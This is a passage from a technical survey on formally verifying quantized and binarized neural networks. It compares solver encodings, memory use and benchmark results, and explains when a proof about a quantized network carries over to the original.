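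These input regions were small. A change of 4 levels out of 255 is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the experiments on training for stability.

### Memory failures on tiny networks

In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) used ESBMC, one of the software verifiers discussed earlier, to turn the network's C code into a bit-vector formula. They ran ESBMC without a time or memory limit on a machine with 128 GB, and they attribute all of ESBMC's reported timeouts to excessive memory use.

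Two of their networks were tiny. One classifies iris flowers and has seven hidden neurons, and the other recognizes vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images and has 14. The networks' activation functions, tanh and sigmoid, are hard to express in bit-vector logic, so Sena and colleagues replaced them with lookup tables for inputs from −6 to 6.

ESBMC solved all 156 queries at widths of 8, 16 and 32 bits when the entries in the activation function's lookup table were 0.01 apart. At a spacing of 0.001, it ran out of memory on 66 of them, including all 62 that had a counterexample at the coarser spacing. The finer table has about 12,000 entries, and the formula has to allow for any entry that the neuron's input might select. These networks have at most 310 weights, so the memory failures came from the encoding of the activation function, not the size of the networks.

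ESBMC's simplification of expressions was also essential. When Sena and colleagues turned it off, every query reached the 128 GB limit.

They then varied the width from 6 to 32 bits. Running times tended to increase with width up to about 15 bits, but showed no clear trend beyond that. On the vowel network, 19 of the 25 memory failures occurred at widths of 7 to 12 bits, and none occurred above 21 bits. Using fewer bits did not reliably reduce memory use on these small networks. The 2026 version of ESBMC never ran out of memory on NeuroCodeBench, so the 2021 failures are weak evidence of how the current tool performs.

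### Rounding as a choice between levels

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the bit-vector formula with an integer program. Their tool, QVIP, treats rounding and clipping as a choice among the levels a neuron's output can take.

The 3-bit neuron from the previous section has eight possible outputs, 0 to 7. QVIP gives each level a 0-or-1 variable, b₀ to b₇. If v is the rescaled sum, k is the output and M is a very large constant, then four constraints describe the neuron:

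- b₀ + b₁ + … + b₇ = 1
- k = b₁ + 2b₂ + … + 7b₇
- v ≥ −M·b₀ + 0.5b₁ + 1.5b₂ + … + 6.5b₇
- v < 0.5b₀ + 1.5b₁ + … + 6.5b₆ + M·b₇

For v = 1.33, only b₁ can be 1, because 1.33 lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The output is therefore 1. For v = 9.33, only b₇ can be 1, and the output is clipped to 7.

Each neuron always needs four constraints, but each extra bit doubles the number of levels and therefore the number of variables. A neuron needs 16 variables at 4 bits, 256 at 8 bits and 1,024 at 10 bits. Interval arithmetic removes the levels that a neuron can't reach. In a 6-bit example from Zhang and colleagues, the bounds leave one neuron with nine of its 64 levels.

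The comparison between QVIP and the improved bit-vector method used 6-bit networks and allowed pixels to change by 1 to 4 levels. Each query had a two-hour limit on a machine with 28 cores and 251 GB of memory, but the bit-vector tool can use only one thread.

| Layer sizes | Images | Queries | Solved with bit-vectors | QVIP, 1 thread | QVIP, 28 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-10 | MNIST | 391 | 315 | 391 | 391 |
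| 784-100-10 | MNIST | 393 | 108 | 366 | 375 |
| 784-64-32-10 | MNIST | 196 | 24 | 122 | 133 |
| 784-64-10 | Clothing | 264 | 193 | 263 | 263 |

On queries that both methods solved, QVIP was typically about a hundred times faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many if-then-else choices in the bit-vector formula slow its solver down.

The first row uses the network that Henzinger and colleagues released, and the 315 solved queries are close to the 318 they reported. But they describe that network as having a second hidden layer of 32 neurons, which matches their total of 52,650 parameters. If they are right, the first and third rows have the same layer sizes, and the large gap between them comes from training, not depth.

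Zhang and colleagues also tested larger changes and other bit widths. The table shows the share of queries that QVIP solved on the 784-64-32-10 network.

| Largest change per pixel | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.9% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 26% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 10.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 75% | 29.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 89.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 100% |

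The 10-bit network has up to 64 times as many level variables as the 4-bit one, yet it was much easier to verify. At a change of 10 levels, its queries took 1.6 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each width, and the wider ones were more robust. Queries are hardest when the allowed change is close to the largest one the network can withstand, and most of the tested changes were well below that limit for the 8-bit and 10-bit networks. In the Boolector experiments, by contrast, all widths came from a single trained network, and more bits made the queries slower.

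Mistry, Saha and Biswas also proposed an integer-programming method in 2022. According to Huang and colleagues, it mixes integer and floating-point variables, models a simple quantization scheme, and ran only on small networks.

### Adding bounds and a search for counterexamples

Huang and colleagues' tool, EQV, uses the integer program described in the previous section, which needs only seven variables per neuron at any bit width. EQV can skip the integer program if it finds a counterexample by search or if the bounds it computes prove the property.

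The search follows gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. Rounding blocks this because it is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. EQV therefore treats each rounding step as y = x when it computes gradients. It keeps the rounding when it computes the output, because otherwise the values in later layers would drift away from those of the real network. If the search finds a counterexample, the query is finished.

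Huang and colleagues added rounding and the two-ReLU form of clipping to Marabou's bound propagation to compute the bounds. If the bounds don't prove the property, they still help Gurobi because they identify which neurons are always at a limit and narrow the range of the others.

The experiments used MNIST networks quantized with PyTorch's default settings and ran on a machine with 20 cores and 64 GB of memory. The table shows the percentage of queries still unresolved after 30 minutes.

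| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Change of 4 | Change of 8 | Change of 12 | Change of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Two of 100 | 200 | 3 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| Three of 100 | 300 | 4 | 49 | 70 | 54 |
| Two of 256 | 512 | 8 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Two of 512 | 1,024 | 11 | 82 | 92 | 78 |
| Convolution with 2 filters | 392 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Convolution with 4 filters | 784 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

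The convolutional networks were far easier to verify than fully connected ones with a similar number of neurons. They have only one hidden layer before pooling, and each neuron in it depends on just 16 pixels.

Bounds helped most when the pixel changes were small. On the network with four filters and pixel changes of up to 4 levels, Gurobi alone hit the 300-second limit on 94 of 100 queries. With bounds it solved all 100, and total time fell from 28,235 seconds to 222. The gradient search helped most with large changes, where counterexamples are common. On the network with two layers of 256, it reduced timeouts from 99 to 50 at a change of 16 levels. Running Gurobi and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

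Huang and colleagues also ran QVIP on networks with the same layer sizes. On networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and with a limit of 300 seconds, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 queries at a change of 4 levels, and EQV timed out on none. At a change of 8 levels, QVIP timed out on all 100 and EQV on 2. But QVIP doesn't support PyTorch's quantization scheme, so the two tools analyzed different networks, and Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only as a reference.

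The QVIP paper's results are a further reason for caution. QVIP solved every query on its own 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, at changes of 2 to 20 levels, in less than four seconds on average. Both papers use the same layer sizes, so how the networks were trained and quantized probably explains much of the difference.

### What each method stores

The table compares rough sizes for an 8-bit ACAS Xu network, before bounds shrink the integer programs. The last row is the real-valued mixed-integer program described earlier.

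| Encoding | Variables | Constraints or clauses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vector formula, constant weights | 1.1 million | 7.6 million | 110 MB |
| QVIP | 78,390 | 1,220 | 4 MB |
| EQV | 2,140 | 4,270 | 0.4 MB |
| Real-valued program | 910 | 1,205 | 0.2 MB |

The integer programs start far smaller than the bit-vector formula, but the solver can accumulate many open subproblems. At one byte for each variable and constraint, as in the earlier estimate, a million open subproblems would take about 80 GB for QVIP, 6.4 GB for EQV and 2.1 GB for the real-valued program. Bounds reduce the QVIP figure most, because they remove unreachable levels.

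A SAT solver follows one line of choices instead of keeping such a list. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination of choices responsible. These learned clauses take up memory, but the solver can delete those that seem least useful.

Memory failures appear only in the bit-vector experiments, with CVC4 and the 2021 version of ESBMC. The QVIP and EQV papers report unsolved queries as timeouts and don't give memory use. Their integer programs seem to fail when loose bounds leave too many rounded values for Gurobi to branch on, which happens more often in deeper and wider networks.

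### The same network with and without quantization

A few experiments cover both the real-valued and the quantized version of a network, but they point in different directions.

Sena and colleagues ran ESBMC on 32-bit integer versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and compared it with Marabou on the originals. For property 1, ESBMC solved all 45 queries, while Marabou solved 32 and timed out on the other 13. Neurify, another real-valued verifier, also solved all 45. The integer format had only four fractional bits, so it rounded every weight to a multiple of 1/16, which may have changed the networks considerably. The tools also use different methods, so the result doesn't show that quantization made the queries easier. Real-valued verifiers have since improved, and in 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu query in the competition.

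Giacobbe and colleagues ran Reluplex on the original version of their MNIST classifier, but compared only its answers with Boolector's, not the running times. On the larger convolutional network, Reluplex failed because of numerical instability, while Boolector could verify the 6-bit version. Exact integer arithmetic was an advantage there, but only at the smallest width.

Huang and colleagues made the closest comparison, checking the original and quantized versions of four of their networks: those with one and two layers of 100 neurons, and the two convolutional ones. A larger share of queries remained unresolved for the quantized versions, and they concluded that quantized networks may be harder to verify. The PSPACE-hardness result can't explain this, because Alsmann and colleagues showed that it doesn't apply to a network that is already quantized. The need to branch on rounded values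 is a more likely cause. But real-valued verifiers have also had far more development, and a comparison of four small networks can't show how much of the difference is due to the problem and how much to the tools.

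## Binarized networks, the one-bit case

A binarized network stores each weight and each hidden value as a single bit that stands for +1 or −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, so a neuron only has to count the inputs that match their weights. This removes the multiplications that made the 8-bit formulas so large, but encoding the count still adds to the formula's size.

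### A neuron that counts

A neuron with n inputs adds up n products and a bias b. It outputs +1, or "fires", if the total is at least zero, and outputs −1 otherwise. If a of the inputs agree with their weights, the products add up to a − (n − a) = 2a − n. The neuron therefore fires exactly when

2a − n + b ≥ 0, which means a ≥ (n − b)/2.

Since a is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up to k doesn't change the condition. The neuron fires exactly when at least k of its n inputs agree with its weights. For example, with weights +1, −1 and +1 and no bias, k is 2.

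Batch normalization only moves the threshold at which a neuron fires. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a neuron with weights +1 and −1 that fires when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Each input is +1 or −1, so the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the neuron fires when at least one input matches the sign of its weight. Rounding the threshold up to −1 therefore doesn't change the neuron's output, and the solver has no real-valued sums to approximate.

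Verification is still hard in the worst case. A neuron with k = 1 computes "or", and one with k = n computes "and", so a binarized network that also allows zero weights can represent any 3-SAT formula directly. But some restricted questions are easy. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) considers a patch of uniform colour that covers part of an image. As the colour value rises, each first-layer sum moves steadily in one direction, so each first-layer neuron switches at most once. With h neurons in that layer, the output can change at most h times, and testing one colour from each interval between switches covers every possible colour.

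### From counting to clauses

An ordinary SAT solver needs the count in the form of clauses. A sequential counter goes through the inputs one at a time and keeps a running total. Let lᵢ be true if input i agrees with its weight, and let r(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i inputs agree. Then

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

At least j of the first i inputs agree if that many already agreed before input i, or if one fewer did and input i agrees too. The last variable, r(n, k), is the neuron's output. For the three-input neuron above, suppose the first and third inputs agree and the second doesn't:

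| After input | At least 1 agrees | At least 2 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | true | false |
| 3 | true | true |

The bottom-right entry is true, so the neuron fires.

Each r(i, j) takes four clauses:

- r(i, j) or not r(i − 1, j)
- r(i, j) or not lᵢ or not r(i − 1, j − 1)
- not r(i, j) or r(i − 1, j) or lᵢ
- not r(i, j) or r(i − 1, j) or r(i − 1, j − 1)

A neuron with n = 256 and k = 128 has 256 × 128 = 32,768 auxiliary variables and about 131,000 clauses. At four bytes for each variable in a clause, the clauses take 1.4 MB. An encoder can drop about a quarter of the auxiliary variables, since the first i inputs can't contain more than i agreements. Without that reduction, a layer of 256 such neurons takes about 370 MB, although its weights fit in 8 kB.

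Other encodings grow more slowly. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) put the growth at O(n) clauses per neuron in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. That fits a circuit of one-bit adders but not a sequential counter, whose size grows with n × k. An adder circuit could handle 256 inputs with about 250 adders and 3,500 clauses. But a SAT solver usually infers less from such a circuit while some inputs are still unknown.

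### The first experiments

Narodytska and colleagues used sequential counters to encode a network with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs. The network classified 95.7% of MNIST test images correctly. Its 198,000 weights take about 25 kB at one bit each, but the formulas averaged roughly 55 MB, with 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The largest had 12 million clauses.

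The formulas would have been much larger if the input regions had not been small. This network first turns each pixel into a bit, so a change of a few grey levels can flip only the pixels near the cut-off, and the rest are constants. Full counters over all 784 pixels would need about 61 million variables for the first layer alone, if thresholds were near half the number of inputs.

The team compared the SAT solver Glucose with an integer program on 200 MNIST images, with five minutes per query:

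| Largest change per pixel | Solved with clauses | Solved with an integer program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 130 |
| 3 | 187 | 148 |
| 5 | 191 | 165 |

This is the reverse of the 6-bit results, where QVIP's integer program easily beat a bit-vector formula. The two comparisons use different solvers and encodings, and one-bit neurons also suit a SAT solver unusually well. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) attribute integer programs' difficulty to the very large constant M in the constraints, which makes the relaxed problem a poor approximation of the exact one. They add inequalities that exploit the network's layered structure, and can verify larger perturbations than earlier integer programs within a limited time.

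Solving a query can produce a counterexample instead of a proof of robustness. On a version of MNIST with photographic backgrounds, where the network's accuracy was only 70%, the SAT method proved 138 of 200 images robust to a change of 1 level, 20 to a change of 3 levels, and 3 to a change of 5 levels.

### Solvers that count directly

A solver can avoid the auxiliary variables by storing each neuron as a list of inputs, a threshold and running counts of how many inputs are known to agree or disagree. For a neuron with 256 inputs, this takes about 1 kB instead of 1.4 MB. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built such a solver, MiniSatCS, by extending an ordinary one called MiniSat. For n = 256 and k = 128, it can draw four kinds of conclusion:

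- If 128 inputs agree, the neuron fires.
- If 129 inputs disagree, it doesn't fire.
- If the neuron must fire and 128 inputs disagree, all the others must agree.
- If it must not fire and 127 inputs agree, all the others must disagree.

The solver still learns ordinary clauses from contradictions, and these can be long. Explaining why the neuron in this example fires takes 128 inputs. If more than 128 agree, MiniSatCS can include all of them in the explanation, whereas CryptoMiniSat-BNN, the newer solver by Yang and colleagues, includes only the 128 required.

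Jia and Rinard's larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10 has about 62,000 hidden neurons, and in one version the average threshold was 124. MiniSat ran out of memory on the clause encoding, using a workstation with 128 GB. MiniSatCS, which counts directly, finished 95% of 40 sampled queries on the same network within an hour each.

### Training for zeros and small thresholds

Jia and Rinard also trained their networks to have more zero weights, because each zero removes an input from the count and makes the network easier to verify. The usual method sets every weight below a cut-off to zero, but this mostly affects the large fully connected layers. They instead gave each weight its own on-off switch and trained the switches along with the weights.

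On a small convolutional MNIST network, the cut-off set 81% of the weights to zero overall and the switches set 84%. In the first convolutional layer, the cut-off set 16% to zero and the switches set 91%. Zeros matter more in a convolutional layer because the network reuses each weight at many positions. Average solving time fell from 756 seconds with the cut-off to 0.002 seconds with the switches, while accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

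The larger network also needed smaller thresholds. Jia and Rinard added a training penalty proportional to max(k − 5, 0), where k is the threshold in their encoding. A small threshold shortens the sequential counter and lets the solver draw conclusions from fewer inputs. It also makes the neuron's output more predictable than a threshold near half the number of inputs would. The table compares robustly trained versions of the larger network with no penalty and with the strongest penalty tested.

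| | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 148.3 | 2.7 | 123.8 | 2.1 |
| Average solving time | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 206 s | 0.009 s |
| Test accuracy | 98.88% | 96.26% | 53.91% | 35.17% |
| Accuracy under attack | 89.23% | 87.82% | 15.32% | 24.69% |

The times cover 40 images with a one-hour limit, so the two long averages understate the difficulty. With a milder penalty on CIFAR-10, even MiniSat, which had run out of memory, averaged 0.2 seconds, but accuracy was 38.75%. The penalty made verification easy mainly by simplifying the network, which greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

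The traffic-sign networks in the annual competition have 905,000 to 1.7 million parameters and no sparsity, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023).

### What one bit costs

Binarization alone reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST. In *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks using Marabou*, a master's thesis at UCLouvain, Piotrowski (2023) trained real-valued and binarized networks with the same layer sizes. Binarization lowered accuracy from 97.09% to 97.07% on a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 100 neurons, and from 98.85% to 97.98% on a convolutional one. On images of clothing, accuracy fell by as much as 6 percentage points. A larger binarized network, which Piotrowski did not verify, reached about 83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for a real-valued example he found online.

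Robustly trained networks lose more. Jia and Rinard compared their small one-bit convolutional network with a real-valued network of the same architecture, which Xiao and colleagues had trained for stable ReLUs. Each cell gives the one-bit result first and the real-valued result second.

| Task and largest change per pixel | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44% / 98.68% | 89.29% / 94.33% | 0.016 s / 5.5 s |
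| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31% / 97.33% | 66.42% / 80.68% | 0.015 s / 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.58% / 61.12% | 26.13% / 45.93% | 0.027 s / 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.75% / 40.45% | 18.93% / 20.27% | 0.033 s / 61 s |

The proportion of images proved robust for the small one-bit network is 14 percentage points lower than for the real-valued network on the second task and 20 points lower on the third, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the proportions comparable in most cases. Time limits explain little of the difference, because the one-bit network had no timeouts and the real-valued verifier timed out on at most 2.5% of images.

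At the larger perturbations, the larger one-bit network had a higher share of images proven robust than its real-valued version. On MNIST at 0.3, the solver proved 77.59% of images robust for the one-bit network, compared with 59.6% for the real-valued one, whose verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images tried. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 22.55% and 19.8%, although the one-bit network was less accurate (35.00% compared with 42.81%).

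The speedups, from 338 to 2,441 times, also need qualification. The times for the real-valued networks come from the earlier publication, not from runs on the same machine. The one-bit networks round their inputs coarsely, to at most three brightness levels per pixel on MNIST. Jia and Rinard chose rounding steps slightly larger than twice the largest change they tested, so a pixel can move between at most two levels and adds at most one unknown bit. The rounding is part of the network, so the proofs are valid, but it makes the search much smaller.

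Complete verification also showed that attacks can overstate the robustness of binarized networks. The sign function, like rounding, has no useful gradient, so an attack has to use an artificial one. On the small MNIST network at 0.3, such an attack failed on 80.70% of all test images, but the solver proved only 66.42% robust. Since every query finished, the attack must have missed counterexamples on about 14% of the images.

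### Proofs and counts

MiniSatCS can't produce a checkable proof because standard proof formats for SAT solvers have no step for counting constraints. Yang and colleagues added such a step to their format. A single line records that a clause follows from a particular neuron, and a separate, formally verified checker confirms this by counting. The solver writes these lines only for conclusions it uses to explain a contradiction, whereas Marabou's original proof mode kept every lemma it derived.

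They tested 125 robustness queries that have no counterexample, with a limit of 500 seconds and 16 GB of memory:

| Method | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses, with the solver CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Linear constraints over bits, with RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Direct counting, with CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

Yang and colleagues don't separate timeouts from memory failures in their results or give the network sizes. But when they turned off proof production, CryptoMiniSat-BNN and MiniSatCS each solved all 960 queries in the full benchmark within 4 GB. During development, proof checking exposed a bug in the new solver that could have led to wrong conclusions.

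The same approach can estimate how many inputs in a region are counterexamples. It adds random parity constraints, such as "an even number of these bits are 1", each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. If 40 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2²⁰, or about 42 million. With the settings used, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Direct counting produced certified estimates for 827 of the 960 queries, compared with only 41 for the clause encoding. Certificates for the clause encoding must record a value for every auxiliary variable in each solution, so they are large and require a lot of memory and time.

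### Sign constraints in Marabou

These SAT methods require the whole network to be binarized, apart from its inputs and final scores. Many practical networks also contain ReLUs or other real-valued parts. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends Marabou to such networks by adding a constraint f = sign(z). The constraint has a positive phase, where z ≥ 0 and f = 1, and a negative phase, where z < 0 and f = −1. Marabou can split on these phases as it does on a ReLU's.

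One of their examples has an input x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2).

Interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −2. A linear program that encloses each sign function in a trapezoid gives y ≥ −8/9. Splitting on the first sign gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. If the first sign is negative, x is below −1/3, so the second sign is positive and y = 0. If the first sign is positive, y is at least 1 − 1 = 0.

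Amir and colleagues tested a mostly binarized MNIST network with 220 hidden neurons and 90% accuracy. With eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds, Marabou solved 458 of 500 queries when it split on sign constraints, but only 218 when it halved input ranges.

Amir and colleagues also verified a small convolutional network for clothing images that combined sign functions with max-pooling and was 71% accurate. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs took 9 seconds on average and the 65 counterexamples 1,318 seconds. They did not compare Marabou with a SAT solver or report its memory use.

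### A smaller file is not an easier problem

In Piotrowski's thesis, binarization shrank the file of the largest fully connected network from 2,796 to 101 KiB but left the number of weights at about 716,000. Marabou's encoding of the verification problem had 2,259 equations and, after preprocessing, an average of 4,023 variables. A dense matrix of that size takes 73 MB at eight bytes per entry, about 700 times the size of the binarized file.

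Even the smaller networks often timed out. Piotrowski ran 100 queries on each of two, generally with a limit of 150 seconds:

| File size | Hidden neurons | Largest change per pixel, in grey levels | Timeouts, Marabou's solver | Timeouts, with Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 KiB | 200 | 5 | 62 | 47 |
| 59 KiB | 700 | 0.2 | 26 | 14 |

Each query tested only whether the network could mistake the image for its second choice, so a full robustness check could take up to nine queries. Piotrowski ran no queries on the real-valued versions, so the results don't show whether binarization made verification easier or harder.

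A change of 0.2 grey levels is too small to turn one 8-bit image into another, so the original is the only 8-bit image in the region. One run of the network would be enough to check that image. Marabou timed out on some of these queries because it treats pixels as real numbers and has to cover every value in the region.

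## Whether a result for the quantized network holds for the original

A proof about a quantized network g applies to the original network f only if the difference between their outputs is bounded over the input region. A counterexample for g can be checked without such a bound by running it through f to see whether f also fails.

### The margin rule

The condition given earlier for pruned networks applies to quantized ones too, because it doesn't depend on how g was made from f. Suppose g gives class c a lead of at least d over every other class throughout the region, and each score of f stays within e of the corresponding score of g. Then for any other class j and any input x in the region,

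f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ (g_c(x) − e) − (g_j(x) + e) ≥ d − 2e.

If d is greater than 2e, f also chooses c everywhere in the region.

For example, suppose g's lead is at least 1. If e is 0.4, f's lead is at least 0.2 and the proof carries over. If e is 0.6, it may not, because at an input where g's two highest scores are 3 and 2, f's corresponding scores could be 2.4 and 2.6, which reverses the decision. The rule then can't determine whether the result holds for f, though f may still be correct at every input.

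A limit on a single output needs a margin of only e, because only one score can change. The two-ReLU network from the start is an example. Its 4-bit version rounds each input by at most 0.25, so the sum of the inputs changes by at most 0.5. Clipping doesn't increase that maximum, so e is 0.5. The 4-bit output never falls below −3.5. That is 1.5 above the limit in the property y > −5, which is more than e, so the original must satisfy that property too. It is only 0.25 above the limit in y > −3.75, so the rule doesn't guarantee that property for the original, which violates it, as shown earlier.

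The factor of two covers the worst case. If quantization lowered every score by the same amount, the lead wouldn't change, so a tool that bounds the change in the lead directly may need a smaller margin.

The rule also works from f to g. An engineer can use a real-valued verifier to prove that f leads by more than 2e, instead of more than zero, and then carry the result over to g. This requires changing one constant in the property.

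### Robustness can come and go as bits are added

It would be convenient if robustness at one bit width implied robustness at every larger one. Giacobbe and colleagues showed that it doesn't. One path through their example network halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5. For an input of 1.5 the exact result is 0.375. The quantized versions drop everything beyond a fixed number of fractional bits after each multiplication:

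| Fractional bits | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If the network chooses one class for results above 0.3 and another for results below it, the versions with one and three fractional bits agree with the original, but the version with two doesn't. Rounding to the nearest value can cause the same problem.

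It also happened on their MNIST classifier. Giacobbe and colleagues compared Reluplex's verdicts on the real-valued network with exact verdicts on its quantized versions, for the 244 images that they could settle at every width. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of images:

| Bits | Robust in both | Only in the original | Only in the quantized network | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
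| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The verdict changed for 69 images at 6 bits, 20 at 7 bits, 8 at 8 bits and 2 at 9 and 10 bits. Changes generally became less common as the number of bits rose, as one would expect, but some images didn't follow this trend and were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

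Most of the 61 changes in the first row probably occurred because the 6-bit network misclassifies many of these images even when they are unaltered. It classified only 73.4% of them correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original. However, the comparison leaves out 56 images on which at least one run timed out. If those were close to a decision boundary, as hard queries often are, their verdicts may have changed more often.

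Even when both networks are vulnerable, the same attack may not work on both. At 9 and 10 bits, 20% of the attacks found on the original network failed on the quantized one, compared with 6% at 7 bits. These percentages represent about four failed attacks and one, respectively, which are too few to establish a trend.

Quantization can also change a property that accuracy doesn't measure. In the network that predicts students' mathematics scores, changing only the student's gender could move the prediction by up to 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout.

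### Analysing both networks together

Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on the difference, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose a weight of 1.2 rounds to 1.25, and its input x lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The original product lies between 0.48 and 0.96 and the quantized one between 0.5 and 1, so subtracting the ranges puts the difference between −0.46 and 0.52. But both products use the same x, so the difference is 0.05x, which lies between 0.02 and 0.04.

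Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, applied this idea to whole networks. Their tool carries an interval for the difference from layer to layer. If W and x are the original weights and values, and W′ and x′ the quantized ones, then

W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x.

The first term passes on the error from the previous layer, and the second adds the error from rounding the weights. Rounding the neuron's own value can add another error of at most half a step, which is 0.125 with two fractional bits. That is three times the largest error from the weight in the example. The tool then calculates how the difference changes when one network applies a ReLU and the other clips.

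A more precise version, which Zhang and colleagues call symbolic, uses linear expressions of the network's inputs instead of plain intervals. The table gives the average width of the resulting interval for the predicted class's score on MNIST when each pixel can change by up to 3 levels.

| Hidden layers | Separate ranges, 8 bits | Symbolic, 4 bits | Symbolic, 6 bits | Symbolic, 8 bits | Time, 8 bits |
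|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 7.95 | 3.14 | 1.46 | 1.02 | 1.4 s |
| Two of 100 | 24.58 | 7.11 | 3.11 | 2.14 | 2.8 s |
| Three of 100 | 55.42 | 14.90 | 5.33 | 3.48 | 4.6 s |
| Two of 512 | 32.43 | 11.11 | 3.99 | 2.39 | 21 s |
| Four of 1,024 | 226.1 | 50.30 | 12.67 | 6.20 | 274 s |

The last network has the same layer sizes as the image classifier in the earlier memory estimates. An interval centred on zero has width 2e. So if the other scores have similar errors, the 8-bit version of this network would need a lead of about 6.2 for a proof to carry over, and the 4-bit version about 50.

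Going from 4 to 8 bits makes each quantization step 16 times smaller, but the symbolic intervals shrink by a factor of only 3 to 8, so some of their width must come from approximations in the analysis rather than from quantization.

When the interval is too wide to prove the required bound, QEBVerif builds a mixed-integer program that contains both networks, which makes the method complete. In 2,700 tests on one ACAS Xu network and the four smaller MNIST networks, at 4 to 10 bits, the symbolic analysis alone settled 60.19%. Adding the integer program raised this to 85.67%, and also giving the solver the difference intervals for hidden neurons raised it to 88.59%. About 300 tests remained unsettled after an hour each, on a machine with 96 cores and 1 TB of memory.

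These results can't be used directly in the margin rule. For classifiers, the tests bound only the score of the predicted class, but the rule requires a bound on the other classes' scores too. The bound also covers only inputs that the quantized network can represent. That is enough for 8-bit images, but if f receives real-valued sensor readings, some of its inputs are not covered.

### Zonotopes

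*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes each network's possible values with a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of adjustable terms. In the two-ReLU network, for example, the inputs are x₁ = 2ε₁ and x₂ = 2ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ range from −1 to 1. Then p = 2ε₁ + 2ε₂ and q = −2ε₁ − 2ε₂, so the zonotope preserves the fact that p + q is always zero, which interval arithmetic loses.

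Rounding and clipping don't fit this linear form exactly, so the method encloses both in one sloping strip and adds a new ε for the strip's width. For instance, if a neuron's value stays between its clipping limits, the output is the input plus or minus half a step. A tighter version, the constrained zonotope, also adds inequalities for each such neuron and solves two linear programs per output. If a linear program takes longer than two seconds, the method uses the looser bound, which is still sound.

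The experiments used ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, around one input point, on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the average width of the error interval over all outputs. The radius is in 256ths of a unit of the normalized input.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif's symbolic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
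| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, constrained ones 0.38 seconds and QEBVerif's symbolic analysis 0.56 seconds. Constrained zonotopes were clearly tighter at the two smallest radii, although at 10 bits and radius 6 the symbolic analysis was slightly better.

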